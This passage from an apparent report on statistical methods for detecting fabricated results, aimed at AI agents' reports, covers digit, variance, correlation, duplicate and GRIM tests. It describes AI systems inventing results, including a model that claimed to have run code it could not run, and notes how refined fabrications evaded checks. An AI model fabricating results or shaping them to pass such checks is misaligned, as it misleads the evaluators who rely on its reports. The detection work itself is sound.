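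Three differences help explain why this study succeeded where the Stroop study failed. The classifiers learned what real digits looked like instead of assuming an even spread or Benford's law. They trained on labelled fakes made by the same method as the ones in the test, whereas an investigator rarely knows how a suspect made up the data. Each sample had 17,156 numbers instead of 25. Sample size may matter least, because the two best classifiers stayed above 95% accuracy on imputed data with as few as 20 genes per sample. Twenty values give only a rough estimate of ten digit frequencies, so the real and imputed data must have differed greatly.

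An organisation that runs agents could copy this approach by collecting genuine result files, having agents fabricate similar ones and training a classifier on both. The classifier should detect the fabrication methods in its training set, but Bradshaw and Payne's results do not show that it would detect new ones.

### Language models' favourite digits

A digit test on numbers that a model types itself works only if the model favors some digits over others. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found such preferences in six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They checked a 22-terabyte collection of training text and found that its digits closely followed Benford's law. They then built a benchmark of seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, in which the correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models produced too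 many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce.

The researchers also recorded the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. These digits were much more skewed and came close to Benford's law. To find the cause, the researchers checked which digit a model favoured at each layer. The preference for small digits emerged mostly in the last layers, in a small set of neurons that strongly favoured particular digits. Removing some of those neurons reduced the bias and corrected some of the wrong answers, which is evidence that the neurons helped cause the bias.

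A terminal-digit test needs about 3,500 numbers to detect a 12% share. But the problem determines the digits of a correct answer, a constraint that doesn't apply when a model invents a result, so the first wrong digits may be a better guide. If invented last digits were as skewed as those, 50 numbers would be ample. Shao and colleagues measured digits in arithmetic, though, and a model that makes up an accuracy or a temperature may behave differently.

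Models also favour certain numbers when asked for a random one. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10, or 1 and 100, in seven languages and at six settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Across 75,600 requests, the models often repeated the same few answers, even at settings meant to encourage variety. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, considered using a Python random-number function in more than 60% of cases. It could not run code, yet it often fabricated a result, claiming to have run the function and obtained a number that actually came from the model's own habits.

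The habits differ between models, and *FLIPS* (2026) uses them to identify a model by how its supposedly random sequences depart from true randomness. An investigator could improve a digit test by looking for the known habits of the model that wrote the report, rather than for any departure from an even spread, because a test for a specific pattern needs fewer numbers.

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no published study seems to have measured digit patterns in the output of the current leading models. The nearest evidence concerns GPT-5.2. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language processing with invented results, and compared their tables with those in 1,012 papers by people. Their main measure uses a separate language model to score how predictable a table's digits are and how predictable its headings and labels are.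 Invented tables usually had conventional labels, but their digits were more often unusual for such a table. They also used simpler features, such as repeated values and whether the differences between cells added up.

A classifier that used all these features reached an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o's papers and 0.883 on 197 papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. The drop suggests that part of the signal is specific to one model. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored 0.66. All the invented papers came from AI and all the genuine ones came from people, so the classifier may partly detect AI authorship. A fair test for agents would need tables that an AI system wrote after actually running the experiments.

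### A screening model and a missed pattern

Some newer tools combine several digit measures. Cao (2026), in *A machine-learning-assisted progressive digit-randomness screening framework for detecting non-random patterns*, built a model for raw laboratory data. It tests single decimal digits and pairs of digits, measures how unevenly they occur, and repeats the analysis on smaller and smaller subsets to see whether irregularities persist. A classifier then turns the results into a risk score between 0 and 1.

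Cao compared 253 light-absorbance readings from an instrument with 255 that someone had made up by hand. The third decimal digits were spread almost evenly in the real readings but not in the invented ones. The real set got a risk score of 0.12 and the invented set 0.74. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.984. Among five outside data sets, the three from articles without known concerns scored between 0.11 and 0.27, and the two from articles that others had questioned scored 0.45 and 0.74.

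This evidence is promising but thin. The AUROC rests on one genuine data set and one invented one, so it is a poor guide to how the model would rank other people's data. The 255 readings also average fewer than three for each of the 100 possible digit pairs. A person invented the fake readings, so the study does not show how the model would handle an AI agent's numbers. Cao presents the model as a way to choose data sets for closer review and warns against treating a high score as proof of misconduct.

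A digit pattern can also be so crude that it needs no classifier, and AI reviewers may still miss it. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 82 research tasks and tested 16 combinations of a model and an agent program on it. In one task, the agent had to review a manuscript and its data, and give a low score for any serious problem. The data were fabricated, and every result ended in the same decimal digit. Only Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the pattern. Most of the others, including Hermes Agent running the same model, found only lesser faults.

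Ten genuine numbers would all end in the same digit about once in a billion times, so a few lines of code would have caught the problem. This case involves only one task and models from early 2026, and later models may do better. It is still a good reason to run digit tests as a fixed program on every submission instead of relying on an AI reviewer to think of them.

### Which agent outputs have enough digits

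Few final reports contain enough suitable numbers. The better material is in the files behind them, if the agent supplies those files.

| Output | Terminal-digit test | Benford test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in one report | Too few numbers, often rounded | Range too narrow |
| Scores from many reports by one model | Possible if the scores can end in any digit | Range too narrow |
| Error recorded at each training step | Suitable if unrounded, often thousands of values | Only if the error falls by several powers of ten |
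| Running times, file sizes and costs | Suitable if unrounded | Possible across very different tasks |
| Instrument readings in a data table | Suitable if the instrument can show all ten digits | Seldom |
| Ratings, yes-or-no answers and chosen settings | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

A model may type out a table of 60 readings, but an agent that needs 5,000 lines of training data will almost certainly write a program to produce them. A random-number routine gives evenly distributed last digits, so the test is least likely to find anything in the longest files, even though it has the most statistical power there. An agent can also start from real values. *SciCheck* (2026) tested three general anomaly detectors on training records whose later part reused the genuine statistics from earlier in the run, with noise of the natural size added. The detectors ranked these fabricated records little better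 than chance, with AUROCs of at most 0.56.

The last-digit test is mainly useful for tables of roughly 50 to a few hundred unrounded numbers that the model typed itself, such as laboratory readings, survey measurements or timings. With 140 such numbers, the test has a good chance of detecting a last digit that appears 20% of the time. However, nobody has yet shown that current models favour any last digit that strongly when they invent results.

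## Tests for too little variation

Invented numbers may be too close together even when their last digits pass statistical tests. Blood pressures that hardly varied drew attention to the fraudulent centre in the ESPS2 trial, and results that were too similar exposed several researchers in psychology and anaesthetics. A variance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce results at least this close together.

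### Why invented results are too similar

Simonsohn (2012) points out in *Just post it* that a fabricator has to understand both what real measurements of the subject look like and how much samples of a given size differ by chance. This variation is hard to judge by feel because people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from, which psychologists call the belief in the law of small numbers. Four tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails one time in eight, but people who make up four tosses almost never write down either.

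Fabricators also have a motive to make groups alike. The first table in a trial report usually compares the treatment groups before treatment, and reviewers expect them to match. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, notes that fabricators who try to satisfy reviewers can produce groups that match too well. Other fabricators don't know what random data look like and make the differences too large. For example, the psychologists who invented Stroop data for Hartgerink produced average response times that varied more than real ones.

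### Testing the spread of five scores

Suppose an agent reports that it tested a method five times, each time on 200 fresh questions. The average accuracy was 72%, and the five scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the method has a 72% chance of answering each new question correctly, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 points.

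To compare the reported standard deviation s of k values with the expected σ, a statistician calculates

X = (k − 1)s² / σ²

For honest, roughly bell-shaped data, X follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Small values are suspicious here, whereas large ones are suspicious in a digit test, so the p-value is the probability that honest data would give a value of X or lower. In the example, X is 4 × 0.4² / 3.175² = 0.063, compared with an average of 4 for honest data. The p-value is 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

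The formula is approximate because scores on 200 questions move in steps of half a point. For scores of 71.5, 72, 72, 72.5 and 72.5, an exact count of the possible outcomes gives a probability of about 0.0008, and the formula gives 0.0006. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

With five scores, the test reliably detects only a very small spread. At the 5% level, it flags them only if their standard deviation is below 42% of the expected value. If a fabricator drew scores from a distribution with half the expected standard deviation, the test would miss the fabrication 58% of the time. With 20 scores, it would almost always catch it.

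### When an honest spread is small

The expected 3.2 points assumes that every run uses new questions. Agents often rerun the same ones, and then the luck of drawing an easy or hard set no longer contributes to the spread. If the method answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, the variance of its accuracy across repeated runs on the same n questions is

σ² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

Questions that the method always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to this sum. The table is based on the assumption that the method has a 50% chance of getting each of a few questions right on each run, and that its results on the rest never change. Average accuracy is 72% in every row.

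| Questions used in the five runs | Expected standard deviation | Chance of 0.4 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new questions each time | 3.2 points | 0.05% |
| The same 200, of which 28 are a coin toss | 1.3 points | 1.5% |
| The same 200, of which 10 are a coin toss | 0.8 points | 9% |

In the last row, an honest agent would report a spread this small about one time in eleven. With deterministic decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word, so five honest runs on the same questions should give identical scores, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware.

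A standard error mislabelled as a standard deviation can also trigger the test. If the 0.4 is the standard error of the five-run average, the standard deviation is 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9 points, and the p-value for fresh questions rises from 0.0005 to 0.011.

The expected spread should therefore come from rerunning the agent's code with the same questions and settings. The statistician divides the reported variance by the variance of the reruns and compares the ratio with an F distribution, which allows for chance in both. With five reported scores and five reruns, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the reported standard deviation is below 40% of the rerun standard deviation. Unlimited reruns would raise that threshold only to 42%, because five reported scores contain little information about the spread.

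### Standard deviations that are too alike

Standard deviations also differ by chance from sample to sample. For n people, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly SD / √(2n). Simonsohn used this to measure how similar a paper's standard deviations are:

Ψ = (standard deviation of the reported SDs) / (standard error of one SD)

In 2011, the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues claimed that people behave more kindly when they stand higher up. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed level, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The three groups of 15 poured very different amounts, averaging about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but their standard deviations were almost the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. These three standard deviations have a standard deviation of 0.54, and the standard error is 25.11 / √30 =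 4.58, so Ψ is 0.54 / 4.58 = 0.12.

For three groups of genuine data with equal true spreads, Ψ averages about 0.9. A value near zero is the warning sign, although Crone and Green state in their review that this is the expected value. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing all three groups from populations with the same spread. That assumption favoured the researchers, because unequal true spreads would make such similar standard deviations even less likely. Only 1.3% of the simulations had standard deviations as close together as the real ones. When Simonsohn combined the paper's three experiments, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as the real paper's.

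Simonsohn had run the test because the figures looked odd, and choosing a test after seeing the data can exaggerate the evidence, so he checked other papers. All 17 sets of results from Sanna's group had a Ψ of 0.25 or less, compared with four of 39 sets by other psychologists. Sanna's raw data also showed that the gap between the highest and lowest values was nearly constant across groups. In one experiment the gaps were 76, 76 and 74, although extremes normally vary widely between small samples.

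The second case involved unusually similar averages. Dirk Smeesters and a colleague gave 169 people a 20-question quiz under 12 conditions, predicting high scores in six and low scores in the other six. With about 14 people per condition and a standard deviation near 2.9, the averages within each group of six should vary by about 0.8 points through chance alone, even if the true averages were equal. The highest would then typically exceed the lowest by nearly two points. The six high averages ranged only from 11.43 to 12.07, and the six low ones from 9.07 to 9.78. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this similar.

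The individual scores were too evenly spread as well. In nine conditions the most common score occurred three times, and in the other three it occurred twice. When Simonsohn drew new samples from the raw scores, 21 in 100,000 had so few repeats. The two irregularities were nearly independent, and no simulation showed both.

Smeesters suggested he might have marked two questions wrongly. Simonsohn replied that marking errors add noise, so they can't explain too little variation. Smeesters also said he had dropped inattentive participants, but this lowers the standard deviation within groups and makes a given similarity between averages harder to explain. Smeesters and Sanna resigned after their universities began investigations. According to Crone and Green, Smeesters admitted leaving out data to reach significant results and said the original data had been lost with a home computer.

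The same pattern can show up in individual answers. The blog Data Colada describes two experiments in which 49 people estimated the size of a coin. The sorted lists of answers from the two experiments were almost identical.

These cases are convincing because the similarity recurred across papers and was absent from comparable work by others. Simonsohn recommends checking for both before suspecting anyone, then contacting the researchers privately and giving them time to reply. For an agent, the equivalent checks are to test several of its reports and to run the same test on reports known to be genuine.

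### Unequal spreads in a randomised trial

The groups in a randomised trial can be checked against each other. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, they should have similar averages and spreads before treatment starts. *Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues, 2005) used this to examine a trial of a fruit and vegetable diet in 831 heart patients. Referees for the medical journal *BMJ* had noticed that the trial's p-values didn't fit its averages and standard deviations, and the journal had asked for the data. The paper compared this trial with data on 838 patients from a blood-pressure drug trial that nobody had questioned.

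In the diet trial, the variances of the two groups differed significantly for 16 of 22 baseline measurements, when chance would produce about one. Average height was 165 cm in both groups, but the standard deviation was 6.9 cm in one and 3.9 cm in the other, a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. The averages differed significantly for ten measurements. In the drug trial, neither the averages nor the variances differed significantly for any of the five measurements available.

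A doctor who secretly steered sicker patients into one group could have produced different averages, but it is harder to see how that would nearly double the spread of heights without changing the average. The researchers concluded that someone had fabricated or falsified the data.

The fault in this comparison was unequal variation, so a test only for small spreads could have missed it. The diet trial's cholesterol readings did vary remarkably little, with standard deviations of about 0.3 in both groups, compared with 1.2 in the drug trial. But the researchers did not base their case on that difference, and the two trials enrolled different kinds of patients.

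### Carlisle's test of baseline balance

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a test that needs only the published table of baseline measurements. For each measurement, such as age or weight, the test compares the groups and produces a p-value. Carlisle subtracts this from 1, so that values near 0 mean very similar groups and values near 1 mean very different ones. The test then converts each result to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and combines k of them by Stouffer's method:

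Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Suppose a trial reports eight baseline measurements, and comparing the groups gives p = 0.9 for each. One such value is unremarkable. Subtracting each p-value from 1 gives 0.1, which corresponds to a z-score of −1.28. The combined Z is −3.6, and if the measurements are independent, groups this similar would occur about once in 7,000 trials.

In 2012 Carlisle applied an early version to 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and found that proper randomisation was very unlikely to have produced their baseline data. An investigation followed, and journals have since retracted 172 of Fujii's papers (Klang and Olsson, 2026, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*).

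Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, work through one of Fujii's studies, in which 24 dogs received one of three doses of a sedative. Between the first two groups, four of the eight baseline averages were identical as printed. Proschan and Shaw add up the squared z-scores:

L² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²

If the measurements are independent, L² follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and a very low value again means too little variation. For the dogs, L² was 0.26, compared with an average of 8 for eight independent measurements, and the p-value was about 0.00001.

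That figure is too extreme, because heart rate, blood pressure and the other measurements are related. If one happens to be balanced between the groups, the others probably will be too, so eight similar averages are less surprising than they look. Under perfect correlation, the p-value would be 0.14. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, which Proschan and Shaw considered unrealistically high, the p-value was 0.0055, low enough to justify an investigation. Rounding adds some doubt, since two averages printed as 12 could differ by almost a whole unit.

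### Objections to mass screening

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle screened 5,087 trials from eight journals. Among the unretracted trials, 15.2% had a combined p-value within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Among the 72 retracted trials, the share was 43%. A stricter threshold of one in 10,000 flagged 82 unretracted trials but only eight of the retracted ones, seven of them by Fujii. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that journals later retracted at least ten of these 90 trials and corrected six.

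Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, gives three innocent reasons for unusual results:

- Stouffer's method assumes independent measurements, but height is related to sex, and lung function to both.
- Many trials balance the groups on purpose, for example by assigning patients in small blocks within each hospital. This makes groups more alike than simple randomisation would.
- Journals prefer positive results, and the balance between groups affects whether a result is positive. Published trials are therefore not a random sample of all trials.

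Carlisle replied that the paper tested a model that might detect fabrication, and that wrong assumptions in the model probably caused most of the mismatch. He lacked the patient-level data needed to correct for correlation or blocking.

Correlation is the best-documented problem. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomised trials and found that even moderate correlation can greatly increase false positives. Proschan and Shaw calculated that if every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, their test at a nominal 5% level has a false positive rate of 15% with ten measurements and 54% with 100. Assuming perfect correlation avoids these false positives, but the test then almost never flags anything.

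In the most recent measurement of the problem, Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials added to a medical database in February 2022. The groups were too similar in 7.9% of trials and too different in 18.3%, when chance would give 5% each. Mix-ups between standard deviations and standard errors could explain nine of the 45 trials that were too similar. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of measurements, the share of trials that were too similar fell to 3.3%, below the chance rate. Correlation could therefore account for the whole excess of similar groups, although few trials would have such strong correlations throughout. Klang and Olsson found no significant effect from stratified randomisation, which balances groups on chosen traits, so Senn's second objection has less support.

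*On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) shows that an adaptation of the method to yes-or-no measurements gives p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude. The warning applies to benchmark answers because they are either right or wrong.

Barnett tried a different model that accepts both percentages and averages. In simulations, it rarely flagged sound tables, but it missed most tables whose groups were too similar, flagging only 16% when Barnett had copied half of the figures from one group to the other. It flagged 84% of tables with exaggerated differences. One huge difference is enough to flag a table, but a difference can't be smaller than zero, so it takes many small ones to do the same. When Barnett ran the model on published papers, the ones it flagged included a study that had deliberately matched patients by age and sex and a trial that had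 labelled proportions as percentages.

A flag therefore can't identify the cause. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a reply to a study of spine-surgery trials, argues that published data can reveal an improbable pattern but only an investigation can distinguish fraud from honest error.

Carlisle's test could be useful when an agent claims to have assigned tasks at random to two conditions, such as two prompts. If it did, the tasks' length, difficulty and source should differ between the conditions by about as much as chance predicts. An evaluator who has the list of tasks can avoid the correlation problem by reshuffling the tasks between the conditions thousands of times and counting how often the new split is at least as balanced as the reported one. Reshuffling keeps each task's features together, which preserves their correlations, and it also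 works for yes-or-no features. If the agent says it randomized within blocks, the reshuffling must use the same blocks.

### How widely model-written numbers scatter

Data fabricated by a language model may vary too little or too much, depending on how the model produces it. When Coronado-Blázquez asked models for random numbers, they kept returning the same few. Simulated survey answers could also vary too little. If a model plays 500 people in 500 separate conversations, it may give the most likely answer for each person's description and leave out the unusual answers that real people give. If it writes all 500 answers in one table, it can adjust later rows to earlier ones, so the answers may be more varied.

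Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that fabricated patient data can look statistically plausible, and that AI could generate trials without any of the traditional warning signs. Their warning is a forecast, because they do not measure how much such data vary.

An agent that fabricates results with code can easily add too much noise. The AI-written conference submission that added noise to a fixed 0.85 reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. If the 4.5 is a standard deviation between runs, it is about what 60 attempts per run would produce. With 1,000 attempts per run, it would be about four times too large. Too much variation is weaker evidence of fabrication than too little, because retraining a model from a different random start adds real variation that the binomial formula leaves out.

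If an agent fabricates scores by simulating the individual answers, the scores will have the right spread, so a variance test would flag them no more often than real ones. Any current coding agent can write a program to do this, but nobody appears to have measured how often agents that invent results use this method.

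## Tests of correlations, duplicates and impossible values

A fabricator can give invented figures ordinary last digits by using a random-number generator, as some of Hartgerink's psychologists did, and a careful one can also choose a believable spread. Making all the numbers in a dataset fit together is harder. Tall people usually weigh more than short ones, for example, and planned operations rarely take place on a Sunday. Someone who fills in one column at a time can easily forget these relationships.

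### Correlations that should be there

Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o to invent records for 6,166 surgical patients and compared them with the same number of real records from a hospital in Seoul. They wanted practice data that raise no privacy problems and were not trying to detect fraud. Their first prompt described the 13 columns only in words. The resulting table was tidy but did not resemble the real data. Half of the invented patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and the average weight was 97 kg instead of 62 kg. Only two columns, one of them the case number, matched the real data.

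For a second dataset, the researchers gave GPT-4o the averages, standard deviations and percentages of the real data. This time 12 of the 13 columns did not differ significantly from the real ones. The exception was body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), even though GPT-4o had calculated it from heights and weights that both matched the real ones.

The average body mass index was similar in the invented data (23.6) and the real data (23.3), but the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 for the invented patients and 3.6 for the real ones. Heights and weights drawn independently would give an average of 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5, whereas the real figures fit a correlation of about 0.55 between height and weight. GPT-4o therefore seems to have paired heights and weights at random, which produced too many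 tall, thin patients and short, heavy ones. The comparison checked one column at a time, so it detected this fault only because the body mass index column combined two others.

To test for a missing correlation, a statistician needs to know what correlation to expect. Crone and Green describe one method, which is to collect the correlation from several genuine studies of the same subject and see where the suspect study falls among them. If genuine studies agree closely on one value, a simpler calculation will do. The statistician converts the expected and observed correlations to a scale on which random error is roughly normal:

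z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale, a correlation from n records has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.05 in 30 patients, where 0.55 is normal. The two correlations convert to 0.05 and 0.62, about three standard errors apart. Honest data would produce a gap that large about three times in 1,000.

At a 5% false positive rate, this test needs about 24 records to reach 80% sensitivity if the missing correlation is 0.55, and about 190 if it is 0.2. The psychologists in Hartgerink's Stroop study each invented data for only 25 participants, which may partly explain why correlations worked less well than variance tests.

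Evaluators of AI agents can often find correlations to test. For example, two versions of the same model usually fail many of the same questions, and longer answers take longer to generate. If an agent reports question-by-question results for two similar models and the results are uncorrelated, the evaluator has good reason to check the underlying files.

### Mahalanobis distance

A dataset with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, too many to examine one by one. The Mahalanobis distance combines them into a single number for each record. For a record x, with averages μ and a matrix S of variances and covariances from reference data,

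D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the columns are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared z-scores. Otherwise S⁻¹ adjusts for the correlations, so a record whose values are each ordinary can still be far from the average if it combines them in an unusual way. For k columns with a joint normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, so its average is k.

With a correlation of 0.55 between height and weight, a patient in the Seoul data who is 175 cm tall and weighs 79 kg has a D² of about 2.8, and roughly one patient in four would be further from the average. A patient of the same height who weighs 44 kg has a D² of 9.9, and only about one in 140 would be further from the average.

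A record can also be too close to the average. Fronc and colleagues describe a method that uses the squared distance, D², to find both records that are too far from the average and records that are too close to it. With 20 columns, D² averages 20 and falls below 5.9 for only about one genuine record in 1,000, so several such records would suggest that someone had chosen every value to be near its average.

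Olsen, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial*, used the distance in a trial of brain-oxygen monitoring for extremely premature babies. They calculated it for each hospital from 31 variables, left out hospitals with fewer than five babies, and set the limit at two standard deviations from the common average. The monitors went through the data once without the distances and once with them. In their first three meetings they picked out 156 entries, queried 146 with the hospitals and obtained 53 corrections. We can't tell how much the distance contributed, because these totals include everything the monitors noticed. A hospital may also be distant because its patients or treatment policies differ.

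The distance works less well on data fabricated from real values. When Bradshaw and Payne plotted their tumour samples along the two directions in which the data varied most, the resampled and imputed samples lay among the real ones, while those made of random numbers lay far away.

### Repeated records and number-bunching

Copying whole records from a genuine dataset preserves all the correlations but leaves duplicates. A program can find exact copies by sorting the records, and near copies by counting how many columns match in each pair of records.

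Clinical researchers also look for repeated patterns. In *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study of an antibiotic, the team considered fabrication the greatest risk to data quality. It checked for centres that enrolled several patients on the same day, reported the same pattern of follow-up visits for several patients, or had very few missing values.

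Single values can recur too often as well. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, measures this with the average frequency:

AF = Σ fᵢ² / Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times value i occurs. The values 12, 12, 12, 17 and 20 give (9 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.2, so an observation's value appears 2.2 times on average.

To estimate the expected repetition, Simonsohn splits each number into its whole part and its decimals, then repeatedly shuffles the decimals among the records and recalculates the average frequency. If the decimals are effectively random, the shuffled data should be about as repetitive as the original. Shuffling doesn't change how often each decimal appears, so the test adds evidence beyond any preference for certain last digits.

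Simonsohn applied the test to two experiments on hand sanitizer in Chinese factories, which recorded use to a hundredth of a gram. In one of them, the values 58.35, 58.36 and 58.38 each appeared exactly eight times. Chance would produce that much repetition less than once in a million times. It would produce the repetition in the other experiment about 23 times in 10,000. The same decimals tended to be common in both experiments (r = 0.54), although they took place three years apart, in different factories, and used different scales. For comparison, Simonsohn ran the test on animal weights from an unrelated study and on simulated data, and found nothing unusual in either. Two of the researchers behind the sanitizer paper asked the journal to retract it.

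The test for duplicates suits measurements recorded to many decimal places. Suppose an agent reports 500 running times between one and two seconds, each to the microsecond. If genuine times were spread evenly over that second, we would expect 0.12 matching pairs, and three or more would occur about three times in 10,000. Benchmark scores are much less suitable, because a 200-question benchmark allows only 201 different scores and honest runs will often share one. Duplicates can also have innocent causes, such as a stored result that the agent loaded twice or a program that behaves identically on every run.

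### Dates, ages and names

Some checks need almost no statistics. A patient's age must agree with the date of birth and the date of the visit, and a clinic that closes at weekends should have no Saturday appointments. Someone who picks 12 visit dates at random will include at least one weekend date 98% of the time. Kirkwood and Hackshaw also used their programs to check for visits on public holidays, and tried the programs on three trials, including one with invented patients.

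The equivalent check for AI agents is whether the reported work could fit into the time available. An agent cannot have completed ten two-hour training runs, one after another, in a five-hour session. Emergencies, typing errors and time zones explain some such contradictions, so the evaluator should check for these explanations first.

### GRIM and impossible scores

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised it for psychology, where people often answer on whole-number scales. The answers add up to a whole number, so the average of n answers must be a multiple of 1/n before rounding. They found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 papers they could test. Careless reporting probably accounts for most of these, since fabrication seems unlikely to be that common.

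The same reasoning applies to a benchmark of 200 right-or-wrong questions, where accuracy moves in steps of 0.5 points. A single run cannot score 72.3%, because 144 correct answers give 72.0% and 145 give 72.5%.

scrutiny's *GRIM*, part of the documentation for a free software package, gives the probability that a value with random decimals is impossible:

P = max(0, (10ᴰ − N × L) / 10ᴰ)

N is the sample size and L is the number of whole-number answers that each person or question contributes to the average. D is the number of decimal places after converting any percentage to a fraction, so for 72.3%, or 0.723, D is 3. With 200 questions and one run, P is (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 80%. If an agent made up three such scores with random decimals, at least one would be impossible 99% of the time.

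Averaging and partial credit make more scores possible. In the table, every score has one decimal and comes from the same 200 questions.

| How the score arose | Step between possible scores | Chance that an invented score is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One run, right or wrong | 0.5 points | 80% |
| One run, half marks allowed | 0.25 points | 60% |
| Average of three runs | 0.17 points | 40% |
| Average of five runs | 0.1 points | 0% |
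| Credit in any fraction | None | 0% |

A score of 72.3% is possible over three runs, because 434 correct answers out of 600 give 72.3%. It is also possible if half marks are allowed, because 144.5 marks out of 200 give 72.25%, which rounds to 72.3%. Even one run marked only right or wrong can score 72.3% if five questions failed to load and the agent got 141 of the other 195 right. An evaluator who finds a score that seems impossible should therefore ask how the agent calculated it before suspecting that the agent made it up.

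Uncertainty about the sample size weakens the test in the same way. The scrutiny documentation describes a study of 40 people that reported averages of 4.71 and 5.3 for its two groups. A group of 20 can't average 4.71, but groups of 17 and 23 could have produced both averages.

GRIM can also detect some misattributed numbers, which digit tests are unlikely to flag because the numbers are real and their digits are ordinary. Suppose an agent got 47 of 65 questions right on one benchmark, or 72.3%, but listed the score under a benchmark with 200 questions. GRIM would flag the score because no whole number of correct answers out of 200 gives 72.3%.

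On questions marked right or wrong, the accuracy p determines the standard deviation across questions, which is √(p(1 − p)). An accuracy of 72% gives a standard deviation of 0.45, so if an agent reports 0.30, at least one of the two figures is wrong or mislabeled. A program that simulates every answer would pass both checks, since its scores and standard deviations come from whole numbers of correct answers.

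### Forensic checks of GPT-4 and GPT-4o data

In 2023, Italian eye specialists used GPT-4, with a tool for running code, to invent a clinical trial. The invented data covered 160 men and 140 women with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and showed better results for one kind of corneal transplant than for another. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), a real trial with 77 patients had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

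The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and another researcher, Zewen Lu, to examine the data. They found that many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Eye measurements before and after surgery were also uncorrelated.

Wjst, a co-author of the group's next study, examined the same dataset in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* and listed seven flaws. No values were missing, which hardly ever happens in a real trial. Some operations took place at weekends, the identifiers for patients' eyes made no sense, and visual acuity had only five different values. The second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed. The post also noted the mismatched names and the odd ages, including a surprising number of 17-year-olds. If GPT-4's program changed all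 ages below 17 to 17, that could explain some of the ages ending in 7 without any preference for the digit.

Wjst did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the operation, though, so did not count its absence as a flaw. This disagreement is hard to settle without data from real transplant patients. The same difficulty arises whenever nobody has measured the correlation in genuine data.

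The group later tested GPT-4o in Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. In November 2024 they had it produce 12 datasets for three fictional trials, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They ran 304 tests on these datasets and found 103 signs of fabrication (34%). Names that did not match the patient's gender, baseline visits at weekends and wrongly calculated ages accounted for 33 of the signs, very weak correlations for 12 and repetitive last digits for seven. The counts depend partly on how many tests of each kind the researchers ran, but simple consistency checks found many signs that a digit test alone would have missed.

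The researchers then produced 12 refined datasets designed to evade the checks. They found signs of fabrication in only 14 of 304 tests on these datasets (4.6%). Four datasets passed every check, while others still had suspiciously shaped distributions or other faults.

Four of the 12 datasets passed all of the tests, but even honest data would not always do so, because each dataset faced about 25 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, an honest dataset would pass them all 27% of the time, or about three times in 12. The comparison is rough, because honest data should almost never fail some of the checks, such as the one for mismatched names. Even so, the total number of failures would do little to distinguish the refined datasets from honest ones.

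### A detector for invented tables

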